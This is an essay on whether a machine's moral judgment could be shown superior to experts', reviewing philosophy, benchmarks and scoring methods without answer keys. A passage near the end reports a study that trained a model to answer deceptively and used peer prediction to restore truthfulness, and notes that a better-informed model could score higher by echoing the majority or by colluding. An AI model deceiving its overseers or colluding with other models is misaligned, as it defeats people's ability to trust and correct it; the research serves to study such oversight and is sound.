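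Nicholas Sturgeon, a philosopher at Cornell, disputed Harman's claim that moral facts explain nothing. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) goes through Sturgeon's examples. In one, Midshipman Woodworth was supposed to lead a rescue of the Donner Party, a group of settlers trapped in the Sierra Nevada, but failed them. Sturgeon thinks this was partly because Woodworth was "no damned good". Another example is the movement against slavery. Slavery is very old, but widespread opposition to it first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and the French- and English-speaking parts of North America. Sturgeon's explanation is that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America.

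Sturgeon also has a test for whether a fact matters to an explanation, which MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) quotes in its notes on him. If a fact is irrelevant, the thing to be explained would have happened without it. Sturgeon says Hitler would not have ordered the killings if he had not been depraved. The same reasoning applies to the cat. The act was wrong because it was gratuitously cruel, so if it had not been wrong, the children would have been doing something else, such as petting the cat, and the passer-by would not have thought it wrong.

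Harman can reply that Woodworth's vanity, indecision and indifference already explain his conduct, and that calling him a bad man adds nothing. Sturgeon holds that Woodworth's badness consists in those traits, much as water consists of H₂O, and that people discover this rather than stipulate it. He may be right, but either way the test is a flawed check on moral judgments, because people with opposite moral views can all pass it. By the same reasoning, someone who admires ruthlessness could say that Hitler acted as he did because he was great, and that if he had not been great he would have lacked the traits that made him so and would not have ordered the killings. Anyone who believes that certain traits make a person good or bad will find that goodness or badness, as they understand it, explains what the person did.

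The example of slavery is better because it yields a prediction of sorts. If the severity of slavery provokes opposition, historians should find more opposition where slavery was more severe. Even then, they would be comparing death rates, family separations and the chance of gaining freedom. Their findings could show that these things provoke people, but not that people were right to be provoked, which is a moral judgment.

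### Feedback from the way lives go

Peter Railton's 1986 article *Moral Realism* tried to show how the world could correct people's values without anyone noticing a moral fact directly. Railton begins with a traveller named Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and that milk would make him worse while clear fluids would help. But if he happens to drink something clear, he will feel better, and after a few such episodes he may start to want clear fluids when he is ill. What is good for Lonnie is, roughly, what he would want for himself if he had full information, and how he feels after drinking gives him some evidence of it.

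Railton extends the idea to societies. A social arrangement that badly neglects a group's interests tends to produce discontent, which can lead to unrest and pressure for change. Railton's moral standard is what it would be rational to approve if everyone's interests counted equally. McGrath grants something close to this in her interview with Pierson and Gibert. She says unrest is evidence that a society is unjust, so ethics gets some feedback, and the difference between moral experts and forecasters is one of degree.

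Unrest is a noisy signal of injustice, however. Railton himself noted that groups who have suffered for a long time often rise up only when someone threatens the few entitlements they have, so a quiet society may be very unjust. Justice can also cause unrest. In 1962 a mob rioted at the University of Mississippi because James Meredith, a Black student, was about to enrol, and two people died. We can interpret that riot correctly only if we already know which side was right. Some who may be wronged, such as farm animals and people not yet born, cannot riot.

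Railton's theory also faces the question of how anyone knows that rightness is what he takes it to be. Sayre-McCord raises this question about every theory that equates moral facts with facts people can observe. David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers move from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. Railton could establish that a social arrangement damages the interests of the poor, but to conclude that the arrangement is wrong, he needs the premise that their interests count as much as anyone else's. He offers his account as a reform of ordinary moral language, to be accepted if it makes good sense of what people care about. That is a reasonable way to defend a theory, but it relies on judgment rather than feedback.

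The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson looked for evidence about ethics in what John Stuart Mill called "experiments in living", and she treated Mill's own life as one. His father raised him on Jeremy Bentham's doctrine that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in amount. At twenty Mill fell into a depression. He asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he worked for came about, and realised that he would not. Reading poetry, especially Wordsworth's, helped him recover, and he later argued that some pleasures are better in kind than others. On Anderson's reading, Mill had tested Bentham's theory of the good by living according to it, and had found it inadequate.

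Mill was plainly miserable, and it takes very little moral theory to count his misery against the view of the good life that caused it. But a loyal Benthamite could reply that Mill had underestimated how much pleasure there is in poetry. Scientists can rescue a theory in this way too, but they can usually design another experiment, whereas Mill could not repeat his youth.

Anderson later wrote about a much larger experiment, the end of slavery in the British colonies. Most enslaved people became nominally free in 1834 and fully free in 1838. Defenders of slavery had warned of violence and ruin. Full freedom came peacefully, and in Jamaica many freed people left the plantations, founded villages and grew their own food. Jamaican sugar production also fell sharply. Planters regarded this as the failure they had predicted, but the people who had left the plantations had no reason to agree. The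 experiment refuted the prediction of violence, but it could not settle whether sugar production was the right measure of success.

Bad moral views often depend on false beliefs about facts, so refuting predictions can help test them. Suppose that 25 of the 60 questions on which the machine and the panel disagreed depend on a forecast, such as whether a reform will leave children hungry. Results could eventually settle those forecasts. If the machine's were usually better, that would be evidence that it judges those 25 questions better than the panel, but not the other 35.

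### One piece of advice, followed

The most direct attempt to give ethics a track record comes from the philosopher Amber Riaz, who proposed in 2021 that moral advisers be judged by what happens to people who take their advice. If someone acts on moral advice, her life improves, and nothing else important changed in that period, this suggests that the advice was correct. If this happens with a high proportion of an adviser's advice, the best explanation is that the adviser has moral knowledge. Observers need some moral reasoning to tell a good change from a bad one, but Riaz thinks this reasoning is so elementary that they could still benefit from an expert.

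Suppose Elena is caring at home for her father, who has dementia. Years ago she promised him never to put him in a care home. She is exhausted and asks a friend known for wise advice what to do. The friend tells her to break the promise. She does, and six months later someone writes down what has happened since.

| Plain fact | What one must assume to count it for or against the advice |
|---|---|
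| Elena sleeps seven hours a night, up from four | That her rest matters |
| Her father has not fallen, after five falls in the previous six months | That his safety matters |
| She has gone back to work | That the work is good for her, and not only something others expect |
| On most visits he asks to go home | That his wish still has authority when he forgets it within the hour |
| She broke her promise | That a promise binds her, or doesn't, when he can no longer release her from it |

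Even someone who thinks the advice was monstrous could verify the facts. The assumptions about sleep and falls, which favour the friend's advice, are elementary in Riaz's sense, and almost nobody would dispute them. The assumptions about the father's wish and the promise made Elena's question a moral one, and six months of observation have not made them any easier to settle. A critic could accept every fact in the table and still say that the advice was comfortable but wrong.

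One case proves little, as the father might have stopped falling because he now walks less. A stricter test would randomly assign 200 people with similar problems to two advisers, 100 to each, and ask a year later how their lives are going. If 70 are better off with the first adviser and 50 with the second, the odds of a gap that large arising by luck are below one in 100. A machine could win a trial like this. That would show that people's lives go better after its advice, which would be impressive and is something most people would want from an adviser.

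The trial would not quite have shown that the advice was right. An adviser who told people to hide an inconvenient will, or to stop visiting a difficult aunt, might do very well, because the trial doesn't interview the cousins who lose their inheritance or the aunt. Riaz accepts that what is morally good often differs from what is good for the person. The testers could interview everyone affected, but then they would have to decide who counts as affected and how to weigh a large loss to one person against small gains to several. An adviser could also change what people want and so make them report that their lives have improved, which is the kind of danger Yudkowsky's second calculator illustrated.

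Even in hospitals, where some ethics advisers work full time, feedback is a problem. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* argues that ethics consultants can become experts.

*Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* concedes that the conditions of hospital work make moral expertise harder to acquire and recognise, partly because they affect whether consultants get adequate feedback on their advice. A consultant who recommends ending treatment may never hear how the family felt about it two years later, and a patient who has died cannot give feedback.

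Riaz objects that McGrath and others look only at hard cases, without arguing that experts should be tested only on those. That is a fair point. Forecasters earn trust on ordinary days as well as in hurricanes, and an adviser with a good record on family quarrels might deserve some trust on euthanasia. But that record carries over less well than the record of an instrument. Observers could check Galileo's telescope on buildings and then give it some trust on the Moon, because it bent light from both in the same way. Family quarrels mostly test an adviser's foresight about people, and hard moral cases stay hard even when everyone foresees the same results. A man who gives up meat because his wife says eating it is wrong might feel healthier, but that would not help him know whether she is right about the animals.

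### Would something like proof do instead?

A field can have excellent checks without testing its claims against outcomes. Mathematics is one example, and Sayre-McCord lists it among the standard models for moral knowledge because people seem to know that 2 + 2 = 4 by thinking about it. Harman answered this comparison by arguing that experiments supporting a physical theory also lend some support to the mathematics needed to state it, while moral claims have no such role in physics.

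Justin Clarke-Doane, a philosopher at Columbia, argues in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) that the two subjects are more alike than this suggests. A proof shows that a theorem follows from axioms, the statements mathematicians accept without proof, but not that the axioms are true. People accept axioms because they seem plausible, or because they lead to results that mathematicians already believed, which is a lot like reaching reflective equilibrium. Mathematics also has hard cases. Georg Cantor asked in the nineteenth century whether any infinite collection is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the points on a line. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen later showed that the standard axioms, if they are consistent, cannot settle the question. A proof checker would not help, since it would accept sound proofs of both answers, each from a different added axiom.

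The main difference between mathematics and ethics may be how much their shared starting points settle. Almost all mathematicians work from the standard axioms, and a great deal follows from them, including the prime number theorem, which says roughly how common primes are among large numbers. People also share moral starting points. Most think that suffering is bad and that one may not kill an innocent person to bring about good results. But these convictions can conflict, and McGrath suspects that philosophers' rival theories each develop one side of a conflict already present in ordinary moral thinking. There is no agreed rule for weighing one conviction against the other, so very few disputed verdicts follow from them.

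It is easy enough to write a moral argument that a computer could check:

1. It is wrong to cause great suffering for a small benefit.
2. Factory farming causes great suffering for a small benefit.
3. Therefore, factory farming is wrong.

A proof checker would accept the argument's conclusion given its two premises. People would then dispute whether a chicken's suffering is "great" in the relevant sense, and whether cheap food for millions is a "small" benefit. A person who can't accept the conclusion will probably decide that the first premise was too sweeping. Mathematicians have also questioned a premise because of what it implies. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom of choice to prove that one can divide a solid ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Some people took this as a reason to doubt the axiom. Most kept it and accepted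 the result, because so much useful mathematics depends on the axiom. Moral philosophers have no comparable body of results that they would lose by giving up a premise.

Logic can reveal contradictions. If a panel of wise people accepts both premises of a valid argument but denies its conclusion, at least one of those three judgments is mistaken, and seeing this takes no moral judgment. This check is fully independent, and a machine could use it to show that people are wrong somewhere. It cannot show which judgment is wrong, because giving up any one of the three would remove the contradiction. It also cannot show which of two consistent moral codes is right when one permits eating meat and the other forbids it.

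Clarke-Doane thinks mathematicians can often leave that kind of choice open. Geometries with and without parallel lines are both consistent, and a mathematician can study both without asking which is true. A person choosing dinner can also study both moral codes, but she still has to decide whether to eat the chicken.

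## Can agreement with experts show that a machine is better at ethics?

Agreement with moral experts is a substitute for ground truth, as was agreement with the panel of ophthalmologists who labelled photographs of the retina. Ophthalmologists are a sensible choice for that job because they have treated patients and seen some of them keep or lose their sight. It is much harder to say who belongs on a panel for ethics.

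### Finding the experts

*Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi 2018) describes an expert as someone whose word on a subject other people ought to trust. Most people already know that there is something wrong with lying or breaking promises, so a moral expert must know much more than that, and other people must have good reason to rely on her. The second requirement is hard to meet because of McGrath's difficulty about identifying moral experts, which other philosophers call the *credentials problem*. The people who need a moral expert's advice don't know enough to tell whether it is correct.

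Cholbi argues that a moral expert has to know the correct moral theory. If utilitarianism is correct, for example, the expert must accept it and be able to give it as the reason for her advice. The philosopher Dien Ho disagrees, because physicists are experts even though quantum mechanics and general relativity contradict each other. Cholbi replies that physicists can live with rival theories as long as the theories predict the same observations. People usually go to a moral expert because they disagree about the verdict itself, which is as if physicists disagreed about what their instruments showed. This is a good reply for hard cases, but Cholbi's requirement makes it almost impossible to choose a panel of experts, because the person choosing would first have to know which theory is correct.

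According to *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, hospital ethicists agree that a patient who is capable of deciding may refuse any treatment, and that a relative deciding for a patient should choose what the patient would want. The article holds that an ethicist's competence does not depend on which theory, if any, underlies this agreement. That seems right, but ethicists learn these rules in their training, so their agreement is weak evidence that the rules are correct.

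Cholbi gives non-experts a partial test. They can distrust an adviser who contradicts herself, can't say why she treats similar cases differently, or has no answer to simple objections. He admits that supporters of rival theories might all pass. Professional philosophers, however, have trouble being consistent.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave moral scenarios in varying order to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order affected the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts. It also affected which general principles the philosophers went on to endorse, although it has no bearing on whether those principles are true. One was the doctrine of double effect, which says that causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong.

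According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, experiments had shown that irrelevant factors sway lay people's judgments about imaginary cases, and defenders of philosophy had answered that trained philosophers might be different. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested this on hundreds of people with graduate degrees in philosophy and a comparison group of other academics. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man into its path. A third involved a disease that will kill 600 people. People tend to choose differently depending on whether they read "200 will be saved" or "400 will die", although both describe the same outcome.

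Philosophers were as susceptible to order and wording as the other academics. Making them pause and think about other ways to describe the case did not help, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that familiarity with the cases or expertise on the issue protected them. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested ethicists and lay people on five biases and found that the ethicists had a slight advantage on some of them, far smaller than the gap between a grandmaster and a casual chess player.

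A machine could in principle be more consistent than philosophers when the order of the cases changes. A tester could show this without an answer key, by reversing the order and checking whether the verdicts change. But current evidence does not favour machines much. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted language models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases.

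Philosophers whose own views were fully consistent would still disagree with one another. The 2020 PhilPapers survey of 1,785 philosophers covered 100 philosophical questions. About 32 percent accepted or leaned toward deontology, which centers on duties and rights; 31 percent toward consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; and 37 percent toward virtue ethics, which starts from good character. They agreed more about some practical questions. About 82 percent thought abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75 percent thought capital punishment impermissible. But 48 percent thought it permissible to eat meat, while 27 percent accepted only vegetarian food and 18 percent only vegan food.

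If the question about food has one correct answer, at most 48 percent of these philosophers have found it. A machine tested on that question would be scored against a group in which most people may well be wrong. Treating the most popular answer as correct would hide this problem without showing which answer is right.

### What studies of machines have measured

One response to the credentials problem is to pick an expert the public already trusts. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) did this with The Ethicist, the *New York Times* advice column written by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer 50 of the column's dilemmas, and about 900 Americans rated its answers slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

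This is evidence that many people would be at least as satisfied with the machine's advice as with the column, but it is poor evidence that the machine's advice was better. People ask for advice on hard dilemmas because they often can't tell which answer is correct, and the raters may have had the same difficulty. They may also have preferred the more persuasive answer, whatever its verdict.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) looked at the steps that lead to a verdict. Six models and a group of lay people read 12 short stories from published research. For each story, they named the morally relevant features, weighed them, explained why they mattered, drew a conclusion and said what other information would help. Then 590 raters compared the answers in pairs.

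The researchers analysed these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which works like Elo ratings but counts a rater's preference as a win. At spotting relevant features, GPT-4o scored 0.33 higher than the lay people on the Bradley–Terry scale. This means raters would prefer its answer about 58 percent of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 57 Elo points in chess. None of the six AI models did significantly worse than the lay people at any step.

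But published stories tend to leave out irrelevant details, which makes the relevant ones easier to spot. So Kilov and colleagues prepared 12 new stories that mixed relevant and irrelevant features and avoided loaded words such as "steal". This time three models were significantly worse than lay people at spotting what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and raters would prefer its answer only about 41 percent of the time. All six models are now out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. Still, a model's score on stories without irrelevant details may overstate how well it would do with a real problem.

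The second experiment also included professional philosophers, whose answers the raters judged no better than the lay people's at any step. Perhaps training in moral philosophy doesn't help with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps it does and the raters, who were members of the public, couldn't see it. The results are consistent with both explanations. The researchers could also have missed a modest advantage for philosophers, because they designed the experiment to detect fairly large differences and had picked the best of several lay answers to each story.

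In *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how closely four models' answers to 51 research ethics cases resembled a published expert opinion on each case in words, phrases and general meaning. The models averaged between 0.41 and 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is a crude measure of judgment, because an answer saying that a junior researcher deserves to be listed as an author can share nearly all its words with one saying that she doesn't.

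MoReBench, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues released in 2025, avoids this by checking for particular points. Philosophers wrote a rubric for each of its 1,000 dilemmas. The rubrics for the 500 public cases have 10 to 30 points each, weighted from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically bad). The tested model writes an analysis of the dilemma, and another model decides whether the analysis meets each point. When Zhu and Lazar rescored 13 models on the public cases, the scores ran from 63 to 75 out of 100.

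They thought these scores understated what the models could do. The philosophers had written lists of points, while the models had written essays, and a good essay doesn't mention everything. So they gave the models the philosophers' task and had a judging model check, for 100 cases, how much of each philosopher's list appeared in the list from the model being tested.

| Model | Share of the philosophers' points in the model's list (%) | Score of the model's essay |
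|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The last four are very small models, and the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, can run on a phone. Their essays scored about 15 points lower on average than those of the three large models, but their lists scored only about 3 points lower, and Llama 3.1 8B's list scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify most of what matters morally in these cases and have trouble only with organising it. That may be partly true, because recognising that a promise or a child's safety is relevant doesn't take much sophistication.

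The scoring probably explains much of it too. The instructions asked the models for at least 20 points per case. For each of the philosopher's points, the judging model then decided yes or no whether anything on the list made the same underlying point, however it was phrased. Models lost nothing for irrelevant or wrong points. Under these rules, a long list of sensible generalities, such as considering everyone affected and weighing short-term against long-term harm, will match many of the philosopher's points in almost any dilemma. Zhu and Lazar also applied a stricter method, a numerical measure of text similarity, to all 500 public cases, and only 53.5 percent of the philosophers' distinct ideas had a close match. They warn that this method can miss a match when the wording differs, so the true figure is likely between the two results.

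Two controls would help interpret the high scores. The first is to score a list that a model wrote for a different dilemma. If that list covered 70 percent of the philosopher's points, a score of 85 would mean little. The second is to score another philosopher's list, because nobody knows whether two philosophers would cover 60 or 95 percent of each other's points. As it stands, the measure can show that a model recognises the usual considerations, but it can't distinguish good judges from weak ones.

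Zhu and Lazar also criticized the philosophers' rubrics. The benchmark's instructions called for points that most good answers would include, but GPT-5.4 judged 44 percent of the 11,450 points too specific. One of these required a description of the bad precedent the user might set by habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. The rewritten version required only a discussion of how much the therapist's recommendation matters, given the user's symptoms and doubts. The new wording raised the average score from 70.9 to 89.3. The tiny model Gemma 3 4B got 89.0, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2.

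The rewriting was fair by the benchmark's own rules, and the original rubrics probably penalised some good answers. But a rubric that keeps only the points most good answers include gives no credit for points most of them leave out, and a superior judge would stand out by making those points.

One of the dilemmas concerns a journalist who must decide whether to write an anniversary article about a beloved band after credible allegations against its singer. The philosopher's list included the points that another journalist would probably write the article anyway and that the other band members might be blameless. GPT-5.4's list omitted these but included the point that the journalist was a lifelong fan and might be biased. That is a good point, but it earns no credit under the philosopher's rubric. Across 100 cases, points found only in the models' lists outnumbered points found only in the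 philosophers' lists by about 2.3 to 1. Many of the models' extra points were general advice about framing the problem or taking practical steps, though, and deciding which of the extra points matter requires moral judgment.

Agreement is at least easy to define for yes-or-no verdicts. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 short items from an older set of moral questions and had three people judge each one. The best three models matched the majority on between 88.3 and 88.9 percent of the items, and any two of the human judges agreed with each other on 88.1 percent. These similar figures don't show that the models did as well as a person, because the first measures agreement with the majority and the second measures agreement between two individuals. If any two of three judges agree on 88.1 percent of yes-or-no questions, each judge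 must side with the majority on about 94 percent, partly because each judge's own vote counts toward it.

The judges and the models also gave reasons, and these matched less well. The researchers measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of moral principles both cited by the number that either cited. If one cites harm and honesty and another cites harm and respect, the overlap is one third. On everyday questions of right and wrong, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. On questions about whether an excuse releases someone from a duty, it was 0.27 between two people and 0.24 between a person and a model. In one item, a driver is asked whether he is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth and says no, because he stole the car. All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people said it was irrelevant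 to the toll, while all the models said it was morally wrong.

Machidon and colleagues conclude that agreement on verdicts can hide different moral reasoning, and the toll booth is a fair example. But the models were only slightly further from people than people were from one another. The resemblance among the leading models is more striking. Their overlap was 0.69 on the everyday questions, so three models that agree are not three separate opinions. The human judges came from a pool of only five people with a broadly Central European background, and the study does not rely on their being experts. A model that scores 89 percent usually gives the same verdicts as a small group of ordinary careful people.

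### The ceiling

Suppose a panel of experts is right on 80 percent of a set of yes-or-no moral questions, and a machine is right on 95 percent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the machine is no more likely to go wrong on questions the panel gets wrong. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If *m* is the machine's accuracy and *e* the experts', the rate of agreement is

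$$A = me + (1-m)(1-e)$$

Suppose a machine answers 95 percent of yes-or-no moral questions correctly, a panel of experts answers 80 percent correctly, and their errors are independent. The machine and the panel would be expected to agree on 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 77 percent, of the questions. A machine that copies the panel is right only 80 percent of the time, but it agrees with the panel 100 percent of the time.

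| Machine | Right (%) | Agrees with the panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the panel, independent errors | 70 | 62 |
| As good as the panel, independent errors | 80 | 68 |
| Better than the panel, independent errors | 95 | 77 |
| Perfect | 100 | 80 |
| Copies the panel | 80 | 100 |

In the first four rows, agreement rises with accuracy, so a tester who knew that the machines' errors were independent of the panel's could rank the machines by agreement. But even a perfect machine agrees with the panel only as often as the panel is right, and a machine can score higher than that only by sharing some of the panel's mistakes. In ethics nobody knows how often the panel is right, so a rise in agreement from 75 to 90 percent could mean that a machine has become wiser or that it has picked up the experts' prejudices. Language models learn from human writing, and developers train them further on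 human ratings, so their errors are unlikely to be independent of ours.

A cleverer argument estimates the experts' accuracy from how often they disagree. Two experts who are each right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, will agree with each other on 68 percent of questions. Suppose a machine agrees with each of them on 77 percent. If we assume that the experts are right more often than not, these two figures imply that the experts are right 80 percent of the time and the machine 95 percent. This would show, without an answer key, that the machine is more accurate than the experts.

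The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and the agreement figures can't confirm this. Every question might instead have a conventional answer that educated people of the time tend to give. If each expert gives it 80 percent of the time and the machine 95 percent, and each departs from it at random, the rates of agreement are again 68 and 77 percent. But if the conventional answer is correct on only 60 percent of the questions, each expert is right 56 percent of the time and the machine 59 percent. So a machine could produce the same agreement figures by being nearly always right or merely by being very conventional.

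Agreement with the panel is still useful evidence of competence, and checking for it helps catch bad judges. But to show that the machine is better than the panel, someone has to find out who was right on the questions where they differ.

### Reviewing the disagreements blind

The machine and the panel in the earlier example disagreed on 60 of 1,000 questions. New reviewers could judge those 60 without knowing which verdict came from the machine. They would need reasons for both verdicts. A third party would have to rewrite those reasons in the same style and at about the same length, because reviewers might otherwise recognise the machine's prose or prefer it. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may have affected their raters, and they suggest something similar. Given what Schwitzgebel and Cushman found, half the reviewers should read the machine's verdict first and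 the other half the panel's.

Suppose the reviewers side with the machine on 40 of the 60 disagreements. If they were choosing at random, the chance of their siding with it at least that often would be below one in 100. This would be much better evidence of superiority than any agreement score, because a disagreement can now count in the machine's favour, while an agreement score always counts it against the machine. The evidence would be most convincing where the panel had overlooked a fact or contradicted itself, since its members could then see the mistake for themselves.

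The reviewers might still be swayed by skilful argument. To test this, the machine and human philosophers could each write the case for the panel's verdicts and for the machine's. If the reviewers tended to prefer whichever verdict the machine was defending, the review would be measuring how persuasive the machine is. If they preferred the machine's original verdicts even when human philosophers defended them and the machine argued against them, skilful argument would be a much less likely explanation.

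No such design can correct a mistake that the reviewers share with the panel. When the Swiss radiologists re-examined the images of 119 women who later turned out to have cancer, they found visible signs in 37. Blind review might catch the moral equivalent of those 37. The other 82 cancers were found only because the women fell ill and doctors diagnosed them, and ethics has no equivalent of that later diagnosis. Reviewers in 1960 who read careful arguments for and against hitting children would probably still have sided with the parents who did it, so a machine that condemned it would have lost the blind review as well.

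## Can moral judgments be scored without an answer key?

Medical records and opinion surveys often lack an answer key too, and statisticians and economists have built methods that score answers without one. These methods use only the answers and, in some cases, people's guesses about how others will answer.

### Estimating each rater's errors

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often each observer makes mistakes in a patient's record when nobody has the patient's true answer. Their method alternates between guessing the answers and guessing how reliable the observers are. For moral questions with the verdicts "permissible" and "wrong", it would go like this:

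1. Take the majority verdict on each question as a first guess at the correct one.
2. Compare each rater with these guesses, and estimate how often she says "wrong" when the correct verdict is "permissible", and the reverse.
3. Use these error rates to work out afresh how likely each verdict is to be correct, giving more weight to raters who make fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

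Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a program that combines the answers of online workers, describes the same alternation.

The method can overrule a majority. Suppose it has found that Ana is right 95 percent of the time and that Ben and Carl are each right 70 percent of the time. Ana calls an act wrong, and the other two call it permissible. If the two verdicts are equally common overall, the odds that Ana is right are

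$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\frac{0.30}{0.70}\times\frac{0.30}{0.70}\approx 3.5$$

or 3.5 to 1, which is a probability of 78 percent.

A machine could therefore come out ahead of people. But the method assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose a machine joins nine people who agree with one another on all 100 questions, and it disagrees with them on 30. If each person were independently wrong 20 percent of the time, all nine would be wrong together on about one question in two million. The method would therefore score the nine as right and estimate the machine's error rate at about 30 percent. It would give the same estimate if the machine were right on all 30 and the nine had made the same mistakes because of a shared upbringing.

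The model would fit the answers equally well if one swapped "permissible" and "wrong" throughout and supposed that everyone was usually mistaken. To rule this out, the method has to assume that raters are right more often than not. This assumption is reasonable for moral questions in general, but it is the point in dispute when a machine contradicts nearly everyone.

### Rewarding answers that fit together

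Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 as a way to get honest answers when nobody can check them. Each person answers a question and also estimates what percentage of people will give each answer. She earns points for accurate estimates, and her own answer earns

$$\log\frac{\text{actual share of people who gave the answer}}{\text{predicted share}}$$

where the predicted share is a geometric mean, a kind of average, of everyone's estimates. If 30 percent of people call a practice wrong and the predicted share was 20 percent, each of them earns log(1.5), or about 0.41. If 70 percent call it permissible and the predicted share was 78 percent, each of those loses about 0.11.

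Honest answers earn the best expected score because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who thinks the practice is wrong expects that opinion to be more common than other people will guess, so she expects a higher score from stating it, provided that others are honest too. Researchers have used the serum to ask psychologists about questionable research practices, which people may be reluctant to admit. "Truth" in the name means truthfulness, so a slaveholder who sincerely approved of slavery would have earned his best expected score by saying so.

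Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, rewards an answer for helping to predict someone else's. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, the predictor, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading a second model's answer. If the estimate rises from 20 to 40 percent, the second model earns log(2), or about 0.69. If the estimate falls, the second model loses points. The models take turns in each role. The idea is that informative answers make other answers easier to predict, much as someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make.

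In the main experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to give deceptive answers. They then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, and it recovered most of the accuracy it had lost. Peer prediction worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters grade the answers directly, even though the predictor had only 135 million. In other tests, models that graded answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger than the predictor.

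People supervising a machine that judged better than they did would be in the predictor's position, so the weak supervisor's success is encouraging. But the roughly 37,000 questions, on subjects from mathematics to law and philosophy, all had known answers, which Qiu and colleagues set aside during training and used only to measure accuracy. Models often agree on such questions because their shared answer is correct, whereas they might agree on a moral question because they learned from the same text.

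A machine with an unpopular verdict may also do badly. Suppose ten models judge a practice, and nine call it permissible while one calls it wrong. The predictor first thinks each of the others is 80 percent likely to say "permissible", then lowers this to 60 percent after reading the dissenting answer. Because the other nine do say "permissible", the dissenter loses about 0.29 points on each of them. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty still gives the highest expected score if all the models and the predictor start from the same beliefs about how the models' answers are related. But a machine that understood more than its peers would not share those beliefs. If it were 95 percent sure that the others would say "permissible" regardless of its own view, it could expect a higher score by saying "permissible" too.

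The dissenter could do better by writing a long answer that also explained why most models would disagree, because the explanation would help the predictor. It would also be evidence of competence, since it would show that the dissenter understood the common view. Qiu and colleagues also prove a version of their result for models with different starting beliefs, but it requires a large and varied group drawn from a single population. Their theorems do not cover models that collude.

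In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), each model answers every question and then ranks all the answers, including its own, without seeing which model wrote each one. This removes the human raters, but the rankings are still opinions about quality, so for moral questions the models amount to another panel of judges.

### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to choose an answer using people's predictions of how others will answer. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one given more often than people predicted.

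Respondents were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and what share of people would say yes. Most said yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expected almost everyone to agree. The minority who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore high. The actual share was lower than predicted, so the rule chose "no", which is correct.

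Prelec and colleagues explain this with two possible worlds. Suppose that 90 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 percent would say yes if it were not. People know these figures but not which world they live in, so they predict that between 60 and 90 percent will say yes. If only 60 percent do, then Philadelphia is not the capital, even though most people think it is.

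Over 490 items, the rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48 percent fewer on state capitals but only 14 percent fewer on general knowledge. The items also included skin lesions, which dermatologists judged from photographs, and the prices of modern artworks. Art professionals tend to assume that an unfamiliar work is cheap. The average professional has about a 30 percent chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, and a majority of the panel does so only about 10 percent of the time. The rule corrected this by accepting "expensive" when only about a quarter of the votes supported it. The rule can correct a mistake that most people make, which is an advantage over methods that rely on a panel.

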